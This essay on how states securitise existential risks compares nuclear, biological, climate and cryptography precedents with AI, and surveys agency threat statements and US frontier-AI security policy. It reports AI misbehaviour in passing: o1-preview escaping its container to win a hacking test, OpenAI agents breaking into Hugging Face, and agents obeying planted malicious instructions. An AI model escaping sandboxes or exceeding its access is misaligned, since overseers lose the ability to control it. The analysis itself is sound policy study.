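*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but gives more weight to timing. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people in the 1940s disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded that it needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armies and alliances had come to depend on nuclear weapons. Deterrence also appeared to make major wars rarer, though any that broke out could be far worse. Leaders benefited while in office and left much of the risk to later generations. The author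 thinks AI could follow the same course if the danger in any one year looks low.

If this is correct, reducing rivalry would not have been enough in 1946, because the two men whose agreement mattered most had not accepted that the threat was real. It also means that states that wait for certainty may find a technology harder to give up, because people will have come to rely on it.

Governments later placed some limits on nuclear weapons. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) points to test bans, rules against proliferation, and safety technology that the Cold War rivals shared to prevent accidental or unauthorized use. One account in Hatz's review holds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw an advantage in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The treaty did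 not require either superpower to put humanity's interests ahead of its own, and both kept enormous arsenals.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention went much further on paper, because it was the first agreement among governments to abolish an entire class of weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and three years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty, which banned their development, production and stockpiling.

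The United States had strategic reasons for giving up germ weapons, as well as concern for humanity. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and worried that cheap ones would help poorer states threaten it. This fits Lewis-Jones's argument that protecting humanity's survival will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. These strategic reasons also make the treaty banning germ weapons weaker evidence that a government will give up a technology it considers decisive.

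The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and it still has no global agency responsible for inspection and enforcement (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). Soon after signing, the Soviet leadership secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under the cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that ran research institutes and drug factories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed infected meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

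Belfield therefore doubts that the convention should count as a success. He calls the Soviet effort the largest biological weapons programme ever, and the only one whose capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons. Sears's standard covers only the agreement in 1972, not later events such as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. However, the American and British offensive programmes did end, and the treaty gave other governments a reason not to start their own. Without it there might have been several programmes like the Soviet one.

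When the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, intelligence agencies struggled to see what was happening inside laboratories that also did legitimate work. A pledge not to train dangerous AI models would be similarly hard to verify if data centres could switch between permitted and forbidden work. In the Soviet case, the national security state itself created the danger that the treaty was meant to remove.

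### Climate change

Climate change is a harder case for Sears, because states did not take extraordinary action even when military rivalry between the great powers was unusually weak. The first serious attempt to treat climate change as a threat to humanity came as the Cold War was ending. In 1988, scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto compared the possible consequences of changing the atmosphere to those of nuclear war and called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Four years later, governments signed a framework convention at Rio de Janeiro that contained no binding cuts, largely because the United States opposed them.

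Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer an explanation for both this failure and the one of the 1940s. They argue that sovereign states depend on the assumption that history will go on indefinitely, so saying that humanity's time could run out challenges both that assumption and the state system. Officials therefore "eternalize" the danger, meaning they come to see it as something humanity can live with for ever.

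The idea fits how governments came to treat nuclear weapons and global warming as problems to manage permanently. But it is very broad and does not explain why the same kind of officials agreed to abolish biological weapons. For climate, the cost to industries that burned or sold fossil fuels is a simpler explanation, and Sears's condition about powerful domestic groups can include it.

### The NSA and academic cryptography

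Private companies are developing AI in the open market, and in that respect cryptography, the science of codes, is a closer precedent than secret weapons programmes. Cryptography never threatened human survival, but in the 1970s a security agency had to decide what to do when civilians began to master a field that governments had dominated.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the United States. When the government adopted an IBM cipher as a standard for protecting civilian data, the NSA helped evaluate it and persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford objected that an agency with enough money could build a machine to try all of the roughly 72 quadrillion possible keys.

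In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let strangers agree on a secret key over an open line, and three researchers at MIT soon followed with a practical encryption system. British intelligence had discovered similar methods several years earlier and kept them secret, but this did not stop academics from finding them independently.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that cryptography papers at a coming conference might violate arms export laws. The agency said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented his students' work himself on the advice of the university's lawyers, because a professor could fight a prosecution more easily than a student could. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents, but it withdrew the orders within months,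 after protests. The Justice Department also advised that requiring scientists to get permission before publishing ideas about cryptography would be unconstitutional.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Many did, and the agency rarely asked for changes. The United States kept strict export controls on encryption products until the late 1990s, so the agency slowed the spread of strong codes even though it had lost control of the research.

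The NSA reacted to cryptography research within a year or two, much faster than governments usually react to distant risks, because the research threatened its ability to read foreign messages. It tried to influence a standard, restrict exports and review publications, but it did not take over the field. Constitutional law and businesses that needed good codes hindered its efforts.

Courts may be more willing to let governments restrict a technology when the danger is mass death. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and the order stood for six months until similar material appeared elsewhere. Frontier AI development is also easier to detect than cryptography research, because training the models takes large data centres. A government that failed to control cryptography research could therefore have more success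 with AI companies.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

These cases are few, and analysts chose them because they seemed relevant to existential danger, so they cannot show how often states respond well. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the early nuclear age is a single example, and the philosopher Toby Ord notes that nobody can rerun history to see how a different decision would have turned out. Hatz searched for English-language works that already used nuclear history to think about AI, so her review can show what people have learned from that comparison but not whether another would have taught them more.

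AI also has far more uses than a bomb, and the same model that helps chemists find medicines may help someone make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero stress that nuclear fuel has to go through recognizable steps before it is fit for a bomb, while no separate "mode" divides peaceful from harmful AI. Both technologies need scarce physical inputs, and researchers have proposed tracking advanced chips much as inspectors track uranium. But chips emit no radiation that would make them easier to detect, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, controlling chips does much less to stop people from using it.

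Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite such differences. The Baruch Plan's failure can serve as a warning against proposals that freeze one country's lead, and bold proposals about AI are easier to raise because statesmen once discussed international ownership of uranium mines. Her argument supports using nuclear history to generate and criticize ideas much more than it supports forecasting that governments will repeat the Manhattan Project.

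AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways that affect whether security agencies would act. First, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what atomic bombs do before the 1946 negotiations began, and the negotiations still failed. AI has caused no comparable catastrophe, and governments do not agree about the danger. Second, Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. Truman could offer to give up America's bombs because his government owned all of them, but a president who wanted to make the same offer about frontier AI would first need the power to make private companies comply.

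## What have intelligence and defence agencies said about AI as a threat?

In public, intelligence and defence agencies have mostly described AI as a tool for rival states, criminals and terrorists. Nathan Sears's theory roughly predicts this, since he thought fear of a rival often crowds out fear of the technology itself. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised loss of control over AI in a speech, and American intelligence chiefs have mentioned it in a few sentences without estimating how likely it is. A contractor wrote the American report known for the phrase "extinction-level", and the government did not endorse it.

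### The American threat assessments

US law requires the intelligence agencies to report to Congress each year on the main threats to the country. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) grouped these threats by who posed them, starting with drug traffickers and terrorists, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In the chapter on China, analysts wrote that Beijing "almost certainly" had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. In US intelligence reports, that phrase means a probability of at least 95%. The analysts also thought the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people.

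The chapter also covers theft. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies in Asia, Europe and North America to catch up in technology. The accusation concerns company secrets in general and does not mention the weights of AI models, whose theft Aschenbrenner thinks could lead the government to intervene in AI laboratories.

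A list arranged by adversary has no obvious place for loss of control. A year later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) arranged most threats by type and gave AI its own heading. Analysts wrote that it was "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In the next paragraph they welcomed the "first-mover advantage" that the United States gets from leading in AI, then named China as its most capable competitor. They did not discuss whether a race for that advantage could make it harder to keep control.

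It is unclear what kind of control they meant. The only other remark on the subject follows a list of military and intelligence uses, such as choosing targets, designing weapons and making uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. Analysts wrote that these uses need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely. That phrase could equally refer to a drone that attacks the wrong people or a system that escapes its makers. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) took the remark as a warning about autonomy in warfare.

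Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, used stronger words when she presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March 2026. She said that people must stay in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She did not say whose machines she meant, so her description could cover both an enemy's autonomous weapons and an American model that its developer could not stop.

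Neither Gabbard nor the analysts gave a probability for such an event or explained how it might happen. This may be partly because the assessment concentrates on the coming year, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence looked much further ahead on other subjects. It projected that the number of missiles able to strike the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and explained how a powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects financial and medical records. No country has yet built such a computer, so analysts were willing to discuss a future machine when they could say what harm it would do. They offered no comparable explanation for AI that escapes control, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already set out the conditions for it.

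AI also has a modest place in the assessment. Its section is about a page long, roughly as long as the one on the Arctic. AI is not on the list of top concerns for the American homeland, which includes drug trafficking, migration and terrorism.

However, a risk's absence from the agencies' public reports is weak evidence that it isn't serious. Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI's role in disinformation or election interference in the 2026 report or at the hearing, though officials had discussed both at length in 2024. Since then, the Trump administration had dismantled government efforts against misinformation. Britain's MI5 still listed election manipulation among the ways states exploit AI. The list of threats that American agencies publish seems to reflect the government's priorities as well as the evidence. The agencies also brief policymakers in secret, so they may know or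 fear more about loss of control than they have published.

### MI5 on systems that escape control

The clearest statement on loss of control by the serving head of a security service came from Britain's Ken McCallum (2025). In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, on 16 October 2025, he said that MI5 needed to examine possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He contrasted such systems with the human adversaries that MI5 has faced for more than a century, so his wording, unlike the American wording, cannot easily refer to a foreign army's drones.

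He raised the subject at the end of a speech about terrorists and hostile states. He gave figures for those threats, saying that MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran in a year and that the number of people it was investigating for state-threat activity had risen by 35%. On AI, he first described current misuse by would-be terrorists, who were trying to use it for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and by states, which were using it to improve their cyberattacks. He also described how MI5's own staff use AI, for instance to find the one picture containing a gun in a large set of images. He discussed autonomous systems only after this, and gave no cases or dates for them.

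McCallum called himself a technology optimist and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but he thought it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm even if it never "means" to. That is an unusual statement from the head of a security service. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence says in the foreword to its 2026 assessment that intelligence provides early warning of changes in adversaries' intentions and capabilities. Such warning could miss an AI system that has no adversary behind it.

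McCallum said that MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should be thinking hard about what defending the country might require in later years. He said they were "on the case" but announced no new unit, budget or power. His remarks were not a securitizing move as Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde define it, because he did not claim that anything's survival was at stake or ask for exceptional measures.

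The speech did give politicians an official warning to quote. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, cited it in a question for debate on 8 January 2026 about what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The House of Lords Library noted in its briefing for the debate that the British government had already paid the research organization RAND to study how to prepare for a loss of control. RAND's advice, published in July 2025, was to start by agreeing on a definition of the problem and criteria for detecting it. If governments still lacked these, an intelligence agency would have struggled to say how close the danger was.

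### Warnings about cyberattacks

Cyber agencies have been far more specific about AI, because attackers already use it. In an assessment covering the period to 2027, Britain's NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of a cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC's chief executive later warned that attackers would probably be using AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale, across the systems that supply essential services.

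The tone became more urgent on 22 June 2026, when six agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. They wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would soon transform attack and defence on computer networks: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They expected the models to exceed the industry's predictions at the time, and to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

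The agencies advised company boards and executives to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can log in to critical systems and rehearse for a breach. They admitted none of this was new. They also wanted defenders to use AI themselves. They listed no measures, such as testing before release or limits on access, for companies that train frontier models, and they did not mention loss of control.

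Three weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of the Five Eyes advice applies to such a case, since a well-defended network is harder for people and AI systems alike to enter. It would do less to address where the attack comes from. Telling owners to protect their networks makes sense against foreign hackers, whom a government can rarely stop in their own countries. When the attack starts inside an American company's own test, the government could also regulate the company.

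Gabbard had given the Senate an example of misuse in March. She said "cyber actors" used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort data from government, health and emergency bodies and religious institutions in several countries. Defense One reported that China ran the operation, but Gabbard's published remarks do not attribute it to any state. If Beijing ordered the attack, it counts as state rivalry rather than ordinary crime by a gang.

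In August 2025 China's Ministry of State Security, which handles both foreign intelligence and counter-espionage, also warned the public about AI. Its warning concerned "data poisoning", in which false or misleading text gets into the material used to train a model. It said that even a tiny proportion of such text could make a model's output more harmful, and that this could disturb financial markets, mislead public opinion or produce wrong medical advice. The ministry was worried about corrupted information and social order, which fits the link between safety and stability that Guo and Zhang found in Chinese policy texts.

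### The cryptography statement of December 2026

In the 1970s the NSA tried to slow civilian research on cryptography. By late 2026, AI companies were making discoveries in the field. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, issued a joint statement with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The agencies confirmed that American companies had recently disclosed findings that affect the security of some cryptography in use (The Paypers, 2026).

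Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets with mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. If an AI model finds a shortcut, an attacker may be able to read the data or forge a digital signature without stealing a password. The agencies examined the findings with the technology companies involved and concluded that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

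That conclusion is reassuring, but it does not rule out an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread threat later. The agencies did not identify the cryptography, so outside experts cannot check the judgement from the statement alone, and the companies that took part have an interest in calming their customers. According to The Paypers, the agencies still urged government and industry to upgrade faster because AI was improving quickly, and they expected criminals and American adversaries to get similar capabilities. They gave no deadlines or technical requirements.

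The government was already preparing for quantum computers, a different threat to encryption. In June 2026 Trump had signed an order to speed up the move to codes that could resist them, and his administration then accelerated the work because of advances in AI. The established response to weak cryptography is to replace it, but officials have no equivalent to recommend for a model that its makers cannot control.

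### The Gladstone report

*Defense in Depth*, a report that the small consultancy Gladstone AI released in March 2024, led people to associate the phrase "extinction-level" with the US government. The State Department had commissioned the report in November 2022. Some readers took it for an official finding, but it carried a notice that its contents did not reflect the views of the department or the government.

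Gladstone's staff worked on the report for more than a year and spoke to over 200 people, including officials, outside experts and employees of leading AI companies. The two main dangers they identified were weaponization, meaning the use of AI for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of control. They concluded that in the worst case advanced AI could pose an extinction-level threat to the human species.

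Interviews like these are a good way to learn what insiders will say in private, but they can't measure the danger. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to talk to consultants studying its risks. Gladstone also asked some laboratory employees how likely it was that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, though Gladstone cautioned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, which was the likely outcome even by their estimates.

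Gladstone's recommendations went much further than anything the agencies have proposed in their public warnings. The Five Eyes agencies told others to prepare for the AI that companies build, whereas Gladstone wanted to limit what companies could build. It proposed a new federal agency to license the training of powerful models, and a ban on training above a fixed amount of computing power. The report suggested that the agency could set the limit just above what the largest models of the day had needed. It also recommended that Congress urgently consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models, and that the government tighten controls on AI chips and pay for more alignment research. The report is evidence that one department wanted advice on catastrophic AI risk, but it is poor evidence that the government accepted the advice, since the government did not adopt the cap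 on training.

### Former officials

People who have left government can speak more freely. Several former officials praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Soares collected their comments in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* Authors choose praise that helps their book, so the collection would leave out anyone who rejected the argument and is a poor guide to what former officials think in general.

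The officials who praised the book disagreed about its main claim. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI's current path would lead to human extinction. He said his doubt might be "a failure of imagination on my part", and thought the speed of change justified precautions against the worst outcomes. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, called the book a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity, and urged governments to act together.

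Others were less explicit. Fiona Hill, a former senior director at the National Security Council, called the book serious in every respect and a plea to step back from self-annihilation. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote only that the issue demands attention, which is a much weaker claim than that everyone will die.

Shanahan and Wolfsthal both wanted governments to act, which suggests that security officials can support precautions without being convinced that AI will cause extinction. But Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and someone who thinks extinction unlikely has less reason to support that than to support testing or emergency plans. Shanahan said only that the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

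Soares also claims that officials are more worried in private than their public language suggests. He describes dinners at which people concerned about AI brought up AI-assisted terrorists, and a serving politician replied that he had a far more urgent fear, that self-improving AI systems could lead within three years to a superintelligence that wiped out humanity. Soares does not name the politician, and the story is about an elected official rather than an intelligence agency. But it illustrates Soares's objection to using warnings about misuse to build support for action on superintelligence, which is that the two problems mostly need different remedies.

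By date, the main statements and the threats they cover are:

| Statement | Date | Body | Threats named | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense in Depth* | March 2024 | Gladstone AI, commissioned by the State Department but not its view | Misuse, loss of control | Yes, with extinction as the worst case |
| Annual threat assessment | March 2025 | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Rival states, theft, misuse | Not in the chapter on China |
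| Data-poisoning warning | August 2025 | China's Ministry of State Security | Misuse, unreliable data | No |
| Annual threat update | 16 October 2025 | MI5 | Misuse by terrorists and states, loss of control | Yes, as a possible future risk |
| Annual threat assessment and Senate statement | March 2026 | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Rival states, misuse, AI autonomy | Briefly, and the meaning is unclear |
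| Five Eyes warning | 22 June 2026 | Six cyber agencies | Misuse | No |
| Cryptography statement | 2 December 2026 | US National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | Misuse by criminals and rival states | None reported |

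## How did frontier AI become a US national security matter before 2026?

The US government used security powers over AI well before its intelligence chiefs said publicly that humans must keep control of it. From 2022 to 2025 it restricted chip exports, tested models, bought them for its agencies and tried to protect them from foreign spies. Most of this work concerned China or misuse. A few definitions and tests covered loss of control, but no agency gained the power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

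### Chips

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government require licences to export goods with military uses. Officials said China was using advanced computing to modernize its armed forces, design weapons and monitor its population. They were therefore concerned with a threat from a rival state. They could respond by restricting chips because training a frontier model takes thousands of them working together, and nearly all the best ones depend on American designs or tools. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

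In 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, then sold China versions that computed just as fast but had slower connections. In 2023 the department stopped counting connection speed, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20.

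The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful, with the government taking 25%. On the same day the Justice Department announced charges over a smuggling network that had tried to export at least $160 million worth of such chips, including H200s. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to match Trump's announcement, and began considering H200 licences case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. An outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales to American customers. Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits. Beijing held up purchases in the first weeks because it wanted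 Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

Supporters of the chip sales argued that they would keep China dependent on American technology. Critics replied that China's main shortage was computing power and that the sales would ease it. Both arguments concern which country leads in AI. Export controls could still reduce the risk of losing control of AI if a longer lead made American companies more careful, but the rules place no conditions on how those companies use their own chips.

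### Reporting and testing

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release and would protect unreleased weights. The tests were to cover biological and cyber risks and whether a model could copy itself. The companies faced no legal penalty for breaking these promises, and the government had no inspectors to check on them.

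President Biden made some of this compulsory with Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 computing operations, how they protected the models' weights, and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. The general threshold was several times higher than outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, the leading model of the time, so the requirement was aimed at future models. The order listed evading human control through deception among the dangerous abilities that brought a model within its scope.

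Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own criteria, this covered training runs above the same threshold of 10^26 operations, in a data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a centre would need about twelve days at full speed to reach the threshold. The regulations would rest on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and target foreign hackers and the states behind them.

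Officials can apply a computing threshold before there is a model to test. But it is a rough measure of danger, because a developer with better methods can build an equally capable model with less computing power. The order also required only reports, so a company that told the government about alarming test results could legally carry on.

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By then the Commerce Department had collected some information from developers and proposed permanent rules for both kinds of report, but it had not finished either set.

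The US AI Safety Institute continued in another form. The Commerce Department had announced it in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. The institute and its British counterpart published test results for an Anthropic model that November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

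Biden gave the institute a larger role in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he signed on 24 October 2024. It became the main contact between the government and AI developers on safety testing. The memorandum divided the tests among several agencies:

- Within 180 days, the institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It would look for help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, and for the ability to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or to automate the development of other dangerous models.
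- Within 120 days, the NSA was to be able to run rapid secret tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks.
- By the same deadline, the Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was to seek a similar ability for nuclear and radiological risks. It would then complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model.
- Within 210 days, the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute were to draw up a plan for secret tests on chemical and biological threats.

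The institute's tests for autonomous behaviour were the closest the government came to assigning an agency to look for loss of control. Such tests can show that a model is able to cause harm by itself, which is one of the conditions for loss of control, but they are weaker evidence of whether it tends to do so. The institute had to report its findings to the president every year, but if it found a model dangerous, it could only recommend changes to the developer.

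The earliest deadline for these tests fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. Much of the work was secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how many assignments the agencies completed. The memorandum stayed formally in force until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He asked the security agencies for standard ways of testing AI and for research into making it controllable, which the new memorandum defines as being able to monitor and correct a system. He did not renew the instruction to test commercial models for autonomous malicious behaviour before release. He also required that no company be able to switch off or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on.

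In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the institute's voluntary agreements with developers and said it would prioritize "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also began to evaluate foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that agents using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were about twelve times as likely as agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

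Loss of control is harder to demonstrate in advance than a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, so it became a lower priority under the new emphasis. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for research into how models reach their answers and how people can control them.

### Buying

The Pentagon became a more important customer for AI companies in 2025. It signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The companies were to build prototypes for military and administrative work, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks. In June, Anthropic also announced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified material. Anthropic said these models refused to work with such material less often than its public models did.

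The purchases led to much wider use. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. It includes Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley put usage in September 2026 at up to two million people a week, compared with perhaps 80,000 people in the department who used any AI before the platform opened. Stanley (2026) had told a House subcommittee in May that the remaining question was how to scale the technology to over three million users.

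These deals addressed rivalry with China. Stanley told a Washington audience in September 2026 that slowing down would be "unilateral disarmament". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had made a similar choice in a strategy memo in January. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the memo as accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may not have meant alignment in the sense that AI researchers use. With two million weekly users, the department has more to lose from a halt in AI development than it did in 2022.

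Anthropic also did joint technical work with the Department of Energy. From 2024 the department's nuclear security agency tested whether Claude might reveal information useful for building a nuclear weapon. Neither side could easily build a safeguard alone, because the government could not share its nuclear secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations. The agency therefore prepared a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to train a classifier, a program that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as those about nuclear power or medicine.

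Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, and that the company had begun using it on some of Claude's traffic. Anthropic ran these tests itself, largely on artificial conversations, so the classifier may not be as accurate against determined users. Still, the work shows how an agency with secret knowledge can make a commercial product safer without taking over the company. The agency could help because the government already knew what building a nuclear weapon involves, but nobody has a comparable list of warning signs for a superintelligence about to escape control.

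### Protecting the laboratories

Foreign spying can quickly undo an American lead. A rival state may not need to copy a model's weights, because a new training method can be worth billions of dollars and a researcher may be able to explain it in ten minutes. Theft can also make loss of control more likely, either because the people who obtain a dangerous model understand it less well or because its first developer decides there is no time for more safety work.

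The most alarming public claims about this danger came from Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, the consultancy whose 2024 report used the phrase "extinction-level". In *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories, and that Americans should assume Beijing knew all of the laboratories' algorithmic secrets.

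The 2025 report "America's Superintelligence Project" draws on a visit to a data centre and interviews with more than 100 people, including laboratory staff, former spies and special forces soldiers. One soldier thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable key equipment at the centre. Its head of security said repairs would take at least six months. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone copy the weights of the company's most valuable model. He said staff had reported the flaws to managers, who left them unfixed for months.

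These accounts support the claim that security was poor, but they are much weaker evidence that China had already penetrated every laboratory. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, and long redactions hide many of the details a reader would need to judge their accounts. Harris and Harris attribute the claim about every laboratory to one former defence official with experience in counter-espionage. They give no evidence strong enough to justify the phrase "almost certainly", and they admit in a footnote that they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets.

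The public cases that Harris and Harris cite are more solid but narrower. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, and Chinese state hackers obtained a key that opened data on Microsoft's cloud servers. These cases show intent and some success, but none involved a frontier model's weights. Rapid Chinese progress does not prove theft either. Harris and Harris themselves credit DeepSeek with developing efficient techniques, which it then published.

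An official might still plan as though the worst claim were true, since a successful theft could stay hidden and would be impossible to reverse. Harris and Harris want intensive vetting of staff and their families, constant monitoring and new sites far from cities, but they accept that these precautions would slow research. A senior researcher told them that well over half of his laboratory's researchers were born abroad. Biden's 2024 memorandum had treated attracting foreign AI experts as a national security priority, and strict vetting could undermine that goal.

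Harris and Harris also take loss of control seriously. They describe a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1-preview found that a fault had made its task impossible. Unprompted, the model used a mistake in the test's setup to escape its software container and win anyway. Twelve current or former laboratory researchers gave them estimates of the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, mostly between 10% and 80%. Harris and Harris still believe engineers can solve the problem well enough for a national project to go ahead. They suggest that an official responsible for control should report directly to the project's leaders and have some authority over what it develops and uses. In a race with China, that official would need a great deal of authority to win an argument for delay.

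The government has offered the laboratories help with security but left them in private hands. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden told intelligence officials to look for foreign threats to the AI industry and its suppliers. At the end of 2025, Congress instructed the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, as Lawfare explains. Trump went further in his 2026 memorandum, telling the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partners may share intelligence, help vet staff, strengthen data centres and defend against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one.

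So far, officials have acted on Aschenbrenner's point that companies cannot keep out foreign spies on their own, but they have not taken the lead in building superintelligence, as he predicted they would. The arrangement depends on companies agreeing to let the NSA examine their security, and those with the worst security may be the least willing to agree.

### A Pentagon committee on advanced AI

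The government also began to plan for systems that did not yet exist. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds used the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) to propose an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Congress renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and put a version of the proposal in section 1535 of the annual defence authorization act, which took effect on 18 December 2025.

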